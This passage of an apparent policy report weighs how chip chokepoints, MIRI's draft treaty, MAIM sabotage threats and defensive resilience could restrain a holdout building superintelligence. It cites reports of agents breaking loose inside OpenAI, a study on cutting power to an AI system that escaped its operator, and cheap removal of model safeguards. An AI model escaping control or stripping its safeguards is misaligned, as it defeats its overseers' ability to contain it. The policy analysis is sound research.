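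Overtaking a leader that has paused is also harder than catching up with it. The present lag is short partly because followers have a working example to learn from. Once a Chinese company reached the level where the Americans had paused, it would have to do more of its own exploration, with less computing power. It might draw level in six months but take considerably longer to reach anything the Americans had been afraid to build.

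Their figure of "a couple of years" for a joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforces elsewhere is harder to check, because almost all the 2026 comparisons are between American and Chinese models. A developer in a third country would need a great many chips, and a few countries control the supply. If it also had to build a gigawatt data centre, construction alone would take about two years.

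But such a developer could download Kimi K3.1 Pro on the first day of the halt and start about three months behind the best public model. A couple of years therefore seems long for catching up, though it may be reasonable for going well beyond that level, which would require the developer's own researchers and far more computing power. An agreement signed tomorrow could stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, but it couldn't recall existing copies of K3.1 Pro.

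## Whether control of chips can replace universal membership

A developer in a country that has signed no agreement can download today's best open-weight model, but to train a much better one, it would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only companies in a handful of countries can make. This suggests another reply to the weakest-link objection. If the members of an agreement hold a chokepoint, a supply that AI development needs and few actors control, they can limit what outsiders build by refusing to sell to them, whether or not the outsiders consent.

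### Who controls each step

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory. Making one takes a long chain of specialist companies, and Scher and colleagues think the chain is narrow enough to monitor. Most AI chips come from versions of one manufacturing process at the Taiwanese company TSMC, and probably only two or three factories can run it. Data centres are much more spread out. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates end-2026 capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States, more than 24 in China and about 31 elsewhere.

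| Step | Who controls it | What refusing to supply an outsider would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, in the US, designs most AI chips. Google designs its own, and Huawei leads in China | Leave it with weaker chips and less mature software |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors | Force it to use a less advanced factory, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
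| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | Stop it from building a leading-edge factory of its own |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Two or three companies, mainly in South Korea | Limit how many chips it can finish, or make it use slower memory |
| Data centres | Many owners in many countries | Very little, since most countries can find a building and power. But large sites are easy to spot |
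| Cloud access | Mostly American companies, with smaller providers elsewhere | Stop it from renting chips it can't buy |

A country that wants to make its own AI chips needs all of the first four steps, so its output depends on whichever is scarcest. Here the minimum rule helps the coalition, which needs complete control of only one essential step. But one careless exporter or customs office can let an outsider get finished chips and skip the first four steps.

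Refusing to sell a country chipmaking machines constrains it for longer than refusing to sell it chips. Scher and colleagues note that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many years. They think a country might need a decade or more to build AI infrastructure if the world had already dismantled all existing AI chips and chip factories.

### MIRI's rules for countries that stay out

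The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI shows what a system built on chokepoints might look like. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Developers could train older models further, but by no more than 10^23 FLOP.

Enforcement starts with finding the chips. The treaty measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Within 120 days, members would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help show whether a facility was running existing models or training new ones. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the owner would have to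 switch the chips off.

Countries outside the treaty would face other restrictions:

- Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Even advanced chips for other purposes would need authorization.
- People and companies in member countries could not fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research, wherever it took place. The draft is meant to cover, for example, a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third.
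- Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, but only under monitoring. Members could withdraw this access if necessary.
- Members would help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence projects in outside countries. These efforts would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to what the draft calls protective actions.

A country that joined the treaty could buy and use AI chips as long as it accepted supervision. But each transfer of chip-making machines would need the agreement of both the United States and China, the founding members of the treaty's Executive Council, because a country might otherwise join, build chip factories and then leave.

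Under this design, countries that join get chips, and the limits still apply to countries that stay out. Whether this works depends on how much a non-member can do with the chips it already has or can get secretly.

### How long a forbidden training run would take

The time a training run takes is

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use)

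An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their maximum speed, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and need 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to perform 10^24 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the 16 chips, because they assume 50% utilization and lower-precision arithmetic that runs about twice as fast. Two years would still be impractical for most people, but it isn't long compared with a halt that might last decades.

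The table uses the 40% assumption. The third column is for a training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest that Epoch AI knows of. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard the chips would be to find.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | Allowed outside monitoring |
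| 100 | 9½ months | 400 years | Difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | Probably |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | Yes |

The last row describes a realistic case. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since.

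Mid-sized hidden stockpiles are the difficult cases. An outsider that hid 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, could break the treaty's limit once a month, possibly undetected, but would need decades to match Grok 4 with those chips. Control of chips is therefore much better at keeping outsiders away from the frontier than at enforcing a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP.

Sixteen chips would also become more dangerous if algorithms kept improving. At the usual estimate of a threefold gain each year, by the end of 2031 they could match in about a week what a five-year run achieves today. The treaty bans research on better algorithms and more efficient AI chips, but a non-member would be free to continue it.

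### Smuggling

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

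In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. He said he had not suspected Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that recent media reports have linked to possible diversion, and that Nvidia was still investigating. The company has developed software to help detect smuggling, but Huang now thinks that "no company alone" can stop it. Nvidia has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but it sells the most important product in the chain and, by Huang's account, can't keep track of where that product ends up.

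Nobody has publicly established how many chips have reached China this way. Senators pressed Huang on the numbers, but the question remained open after the hearing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

Estimates for components are better. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about 430,000 with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and another 80,000 with more recently smuggled memory. If so, about a third of this year's production depends on parts that the export controls were supposed to keep out.

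The controls are still useful despite these leaks. A smuggled chip costs more, comes without normal support and may be hard to replace. Smuggling is an expensive and unreliable source for a frontier developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips. But judging by the table, a project that needs only 10^24 FLOP could manage with one or two successful shipments.

### Renting chips abroad, and the November rule

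A company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes the situation before November 2026, when cloud customers faced no cap on remote access, even to chips more advanced than those China could import. How much Chinese companies rented was unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like the identity checks banks make on customers to know how China is using American chips.

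The United States closed part of this gap with a new rule on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said it wanted to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including those that take on such customers later. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

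A chokepoint binds outsiders because they depend on the supply it controls. A data centre owner in Malaysia who needs American chips has to follow American rules, even if the owner has no say in American law and Malaysia has agreed to nothing.

The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% use, that many chips would take about 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty, so a Chinese company could break that limit without triggering the new licence requirement. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company might stay below it by renting from several unconnected providers, though training one model across them would be slow and awkward. The rule would do much more to prevent a run the size of Grok 4's, which would take 760 chips about 52 years.

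The same rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

However, the rule narrows the American system in one respect, by formally scrapping most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration said four months later that it would not enforce. That rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put controls on some model weights. The current controls concentrate on China and places from which chips might reach it. They could be a starting point for restraining any holdout, though the United States didn't design them for that purpose.

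### How far Huawei has got

China is the best test so far of denying a country advanced chips, because the United States has been tightening controls on its access to them and to chip-making equipment since October 2022. Huawei still makes AI chips, but it is a long way behind Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the processing performance of an Nvidia H100.

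High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest input. In the longer report behind that article, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

That constraint should ease as Chinese memory factories expand, and processor performance will then matter more. Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older equipment that prints circuits less densely. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to make up some of the difference by stacking layers of circuits starting in 2030, but Nvidia expects to do something similar in 2028.

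Satellite images also show the gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to count the cooling units on Huawei's buildings at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. From that count it estimates how much power the buildings could use, and then which chips Huawei probably installed. It concludes that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

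The Chinese developer Z.ai may have a much bigger site than Horinger, whose AI buildings have room for at most 286 megawatts of computing equipment. According to a report covered by James (2026) in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. If the report is right, Z.ai has probably filled only a small part of the site, because Cottier and Bye searched widely for large Chinese sites and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

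A country far behind in total computing power can still be dangerous. At 40% utilization, Horinger could reach 10^24 FLOP in under nine hours. It could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, or three and a half to thirteen months across Cottier and Bye's range. Colossus 2 could complete the same run in about two weeks.

Those times assume that Huawei's chips perform as well in practice as they do on paper, which they probably don't. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but says they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of one of its models, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Denying chips to China has made training there slower and more expensive but has not prevented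 it.

Most of the chips at Horinger, one of China's largest data centres for domestic AI chips, are 910Cs, the model in which the teardown found foreign parts. The site is therefore evidence of leakage as well as of Chinese progress. Once stocks of those parts run out, Huawei will find it harder to build another site like it until Chinese memory production catches up.

### Where the chokepoints stop working

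Chokepoints are most effective against a country that has no chip industry and wants to train a new frontier model. It would need tens of thousands of chips, replacements every few years, and a large, visible site. It couldn't easily buy the chips from China. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that by September Huawei had shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home. Most governments' refusal to sign would therefore matter little as long as the suppliers continued to cooperate.

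Models that are already public are a different problem, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with published weights, but hope to prevent large modifications. However, 16 unmonitored chips could carry out 10^23 FLOP of further training, the most the treaty allows, in about six months, and removing a model's safeguards takes much less computation.

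Specialized models can be small enough to escape the controls. Training AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took less than a third of the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty's monitoring starts, and 16 H100s could do it in under a week. Limits on chips would not stop a small group with half a million dollars from getting a similar tool for designing biological weapons.

The hardest case is a holdout that also supplies chips. Huawei expects to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s this year, by Epoch AI's estimate, enough to fill ten more sites like Horinger. If China stayed outside an agreement, the members could slow it down by withholding lithography machines and memory, but it already has more than enough chips to break a limit of 10^24. China's own industry may also reduce its dependence on those imports in the 2030s, and the halt that Scher and colleagues want could last for decades.

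China can also retaliate against a coalition that tries to cut it off from chips, because the coalition's chip makers depend on China. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to China to restart Chinese shipments of essential supply-chain materials.

The holdout could equally be the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control steps in chip production that Nvidia can't do without, so in theory they could restrain American developers. But they rely on the United States for military protection, and it's hard to imagine them trying.

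Suppliers also have to keep refusing very profitable sales. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A single policy change in Washington could therefore undo years of denying China chips, even without smuggling.

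Scher and colleagues deal with the supplier problem by making China a founding member of their treaty, with a veto over its main decisions. That would put nearly all the world's AI chip production under the same rules, and the remaining countries would have few ways around them. But the coalition couldn't start by binding China without its consent, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree first.

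## Whether threats can restrain a holdout

A threat does not require the consent of the country it targets. If China refused to sign an agreement and made its own chips, it might still hold back from building superintelligence because it expected other governments to wreck the project. The same could be true of the United States. Such deterrence can work by denial, which convinces an actor that its attempt would fail, or by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the attempt succeeded.

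### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave the idea its best-known form, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a government has two reasons to fear a rival that is close to building superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the system to develop weapons that nobody could resist, such as a missile defence good enough to cancel out other countries' nuclear forces. Since its survival is at stake either way, the government will sabotage the project before it is finished, so a rival that understands this has little reason to start.

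Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become very large.

Their ladder of responses rises from spying to war:

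1. Espionage, such as reading developers' messages or breaking into their phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat might be enough by itself because large AI projects are hard to protect. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think the United States and China are already in this position, without negotiating it. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another,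 put data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their AI projects.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this as the size of the prize, *V*\*, that would make a first strike worthwhile:

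*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the upfront cost. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. A prize of about 12 is enough to justify the strike if π is 90%, but the prize must be 910 if π is 10%.

The winner of a race to superintelligence would face no such retaliation. If its system worked as intended, the loser would be too weak to respond, and if the system escaped control, both would suffer. A threat to retaliate afterwards is therefore useless, and any sabotage has to happen before the superintelligence is built.

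In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible preparations, clear attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, including whether an attack on an AI project would succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this objection applies the wrong standard to MAIM. MAIM relies on pre-emption, so a sabotaged project has failed whether or not its owner can identify the saboteur. This answers the attribution problem well, but it makes MAIM depend more on the sabotage working and on governments acting in time.

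### Five requirements and four possible holdouts

To deter a dangerous project, a government must find out about it, know who is responsible, make clear what it will not tolerate, and be able to stop or punish the project. The people running the project must also care enough about the consequences to change their plans. How well these conditions hold depends on who the holdout is.

| Requirement | Rival great power | Small state hosting a laboratory | Company acting without its government's knowledge | Terrorist group |
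|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Large sites are visible, but progress inside them is not | Likely for a large site | Uncertain, even for its own government | Unlikely |
| Attribution | Usually easy | Usually easy, though the owner may be foreign | Others may blame the state | Often possible only after an attack |
| Clear red line | Blurred | Easier, if others set it at large training runs | Blurred, and the company may never have heard of it | Clear, since any work on a mass-casualty weapon crosses it |
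| Means to act | Enough to delay, probably not to stop | Strong, unless the state has a powerful protector | Strong for its own government, if the law lets it act quickly | Weak, with few fixed targets |
| Weighs costs | Yes, but the prize is enormous | Usually | Usually, unless it is sure its system is safe | Often not |

### A rival great power

Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm may not be visible from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials from two American administrations in January 2025. Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a superintelligence project that doesn't exist, or it might miss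 a new design and respond too late.

It is also unclear when a rival would have crossed the red line. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI will take over research gradually, so there may be no identifiable moment when a recursion begins. Waiting until then would also leave intervention very late. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the early stages are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers, but this has not led anyone to bomb a data centre.

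Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no one has taken down the US power grid. But this comparison helps less than it seems to, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a government could get most of the way to automated research before its rivals agreed that anything had changed.

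Sabotage also might not stop a holdout. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually go back to one from before the damage. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. The sample is small, but the results fit the technical argument.

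Physical attacks have a similar problem. In a commentary on MAIM, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he and two colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. But it's hard to see how a government could credibly threaten that over a training run.

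Some arithmetic shows why partial sabotage is such a weak threat. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain from finishing its project, *C* what it loses if sabotage stops it, and *s* the probability that sabotage does stop it. Measure both *G* and *C* against what the state would have if it gave up voluntarily. The threat works only if

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

If a state would gain ten times as much from completing its programme as it would lose from sabotage, the threat of sabotage deters it only if sabotage has a better than 91% chance of success. According to the RAND commentary, a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed. In that case the extra loss from sabotage, *C*, is close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter the state.

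Adding a punishment makes deterrence much easier. If the loss from the punishment were twice the gain, a 33% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter a holdout, assuming the punishment came only when the sabotage worked. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from attacks on AI projects towards threats against everything else a country values, which is much more dangerous.

A great power can also threaten to retaliate against sabotage. The 2018 American nuclear posture review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, urges the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Each such warning or commitment makes China's threat to sabotage an American project less believable. Rendall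 and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Delaney puts numbers on the case where the United States leads and China makes the threats:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% |
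| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney treats the claims as largely independent. They still suggest that MAIM is a possibility worth planning for but not one to rely on.

### A small state, a company and a terrorist group

An ordinary small state is the easiest holdout to deter. It can't answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, it depends on other countries for chips and trade, and a site large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. Other governments could also set the red line much earlier. Abecassis suggests moving it from automated research to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see. Great powers already have so many of both that such a line could work on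 them only if they agreed to it.

However, a laboratory may not belong to the country that hosts it. If an American company trained a dangerous model in a small country, anyone who attacked the building would be attacking American property. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't count on threats to restrain small pariah states. They class these states with terrorists as "rogue actors" who are too unpredictable to deter, and would keep chips away from them instead.

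Threatening a government does little to restrain a company whose work the government doesn't know about. The threat gives the government a reason to look, but it might not find out in time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who want to stop the development of superintelligence, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and that the company did not disclose it until the end of July. If a recursion takes only months, such a delay could use up much of the warning time.

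A government that knows about a holdout may still be unable to stop it quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American officials could cut off electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Backup generators could also keep a data centre running after it lost its grid connection. A company's deliberate project would be easier to locate than an escaped system, but a president under pressure from Beijing to stop the project might face some of the same legal delays.

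Beijing might not believe that the US president was unaware of a private company's secret project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A secret company project could therefore provoke an attack on the United States even if the country's leaders didn't know about it.

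Threats are least useful against terrorists. Punishment doesn't deter the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered for it. Groups that hold territory or want political power are easier to deter because they have more to lose, and other governments can threaten the states that shelter them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence is the wrong tool for terrorists and want to restrict what they can obtain by tracking chips, protecting unreleased models and blocking dangerous requests. These measures can't recover an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

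### Developers who believe their system is safe

Deterrence works only if the target knows it is doing something dangerous and can decide to stop. A developer that believes its system is safe sees only the benefits of continuing and the chance that somebody will interfere.

The formula for sabotage can include this belief. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the developer, that losing control would cost it 100, and that it thinks the probability of losing control is *q*. Its expected gain from an undisturbed project is

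*G* = 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*

If the developer puts *q* above about 9%, *G* is negative and the developer stops without any threat. If it puts *q* at 1%, *G* is 8.9, and sabotage that would cost it 1 needs a 90% chance of success to deter it. A threat therefore matters only when the developer thinks the danger is small, and then the sabotage has to be very likely to succeed.

Threats could even make the optimist hurry. Like the company in Dearnaley's example, it may think the world is safer if it finishes first. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues write that a developer who reached superintelligence before the threatened attack could then block it. The optimist therefore has good reason to work faster and in secret.

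In October, *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposed a penalty that might reach a holdout developer. Companies and countries would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by breaking it. The superintelligence would impose the penalty. It would probably know about the agreement from its training data, and if it shared human values, it would recognize the treachery and either punish its makers or refuse to reward them.

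The idea is attractive because the penalty is most believable to a developer who is confident that its system has good values, and a developer without that confidence already has a reason to stop. It also doesn't require unanimous support, or any government to detect the project or attack anything.

But a developer might prefer a system that obeys it and ignores other people's treaties. Manheim thinks building such a system would be self-defeating because nobody could trust it, though the developer may not agree. The developer might also expect a benevolent superintelligence to forgive a broken promise that turned out well for everyone. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems about right. The threat also can't replace an agreement, because it applies only if there is one to break.

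### The risk of causing a war

Mazarr and his colleagues' most serious objection is that MAIM would make the world more dangerous. Each side would watch the other's laboratories, ready to attack at a point that nobody can define. Mazarr and his colleagues call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy.

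Arnold describes how this could go wrong even if neither government wanted a fight. One thinks that its rival believes it is close to superintelligence and will soon attack, so it attacks first. The rival can predict this and has the same reason to move early.

Better security at AI projects could make deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence a promising strategy but note that AI projects may become very resistant to spies and hackers. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, so a crisis would start near the highest level of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping projects easy to sabotage, which would avoid this problem but also make it easier for rivals to steal from them, and each theft adds another developer with a frontier model.

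Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. Governments would spy on one another and consider sabotage even if the term MAIM did not exist. A country such as Russia, which has nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. They argue that a known sequence of escalating responses is safer than panic and would also give governments a reason to accept inspections, which could eventually support an enforceable treaty.

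They are probably right that the fear would exist anyway, but it is less clear how threats would lead to inspections. Abecassis calls the original argument circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and needs a believable threat to get the inspections.

Later proposals try to reduce the fear instead. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy its rivals. But a country with overwhelming power might change its mind, and nobody could then hold it to its promise. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance could still prevent a war, since rivals will be unsure whether such power is possible. Mazarr proposes that the two countries pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so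 no single moment would justify a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience, and say explicitly that their strategy does not aim to slow AI down.

These proposals might well make war less likely, but they don't restrain a holdout. If the main danger is that somebody loses control of a superintelligence, a pledge to leave everyone's project alone also protects any project at risk of losing control.

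### Which gaps threats could fill

Threats are most clearly useful against a small state without nuclear weapons that already has enough chips to train a frontier model, perhaps because it bought them before an agreement began or left the agreement later. Export controls work slowly against such a state, while a threat could work at once. MIRI's treaty keeps force in reserve for roughly this purpose. Between the United States and China, threats might delay either country by some months and make an agreement more attractive to both, but they are unlikely to restrain either for the decades that MIRI thinks a halt could need.

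Relying on threats also creates a different weak link, because any government able to attack could do so by mistake. Suppose five governments are watching a harmless project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a recursion is under way. If each would attack on its own judgement, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to starting a war as well. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone attacked would reduce the risk of a mistake, but it could also let a holdout's allies protect it by refusing to agree.

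## Whether defences can contain what nobody prevented

A holdout that ignores every threat and already has its chips may still fail to cause a catastrophe if everyone else has enough defensive capacity. This is the ability to block, absorb or recover from harm after someone has built or released a dangerous system. The world could then survive a reckless developer without anyone having to control every country. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience rests on the same hope.

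### Protecting the target instead of policing the attacker

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his version of this idea defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to prefer ones that don't give more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, open-source vaccines and more secure software. He later described the approach as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", in contrast to the worldwide surveillance that discussions of Bostrom's hypothesis often assume. He warned that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defence system and use it to attack.

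In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Efforts to manage the most advanced AI mostly act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes both as given and tries to reduce the damage that results, much as a sea wall reduces the damage from climate change without cutting emissions. Adapting to the threat of a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, for example, could mean detecting intruders sooner, using AI to repair flaws, giving hospitals backup power and rehearsing how to restart the grid. Bernardi and colleagues expect some countries to remain permissive even if others require safeguards, so they want adaptation alongside controls on AI.

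In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that terrorists will try to misuse AI and that even a single attack could be catastrophic. But, like Narayanan and Kapoor, she thinks trying to restrict a fixed capability forever is futile. She describes the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide spread as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Modest delays to open releases lengthen this buffer, and so do better forecasts, because they let defenders start work before the capability exists.

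Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. The buffer for advanced hacking was shorter, with about five months between Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM-5.3. Five months is long enough to patch a web browser, but probably not to retrain the staff of every water company. Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years.

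### Engineered pathogens

Toner's list of biological defences covers several stages of an attack, though she offers it as a sketch and not as expert advice. The times in this table are rough.

| Defence | What it does | Time needed | If one country doesn't do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Stops people from buying the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen | Little per order, once a supplier has a screening system | An attacker can order from a supplier there |
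| Early detection | Finds an outbreak while it is small | Days to weeks | The alarm comes later if the outbreak starts there |
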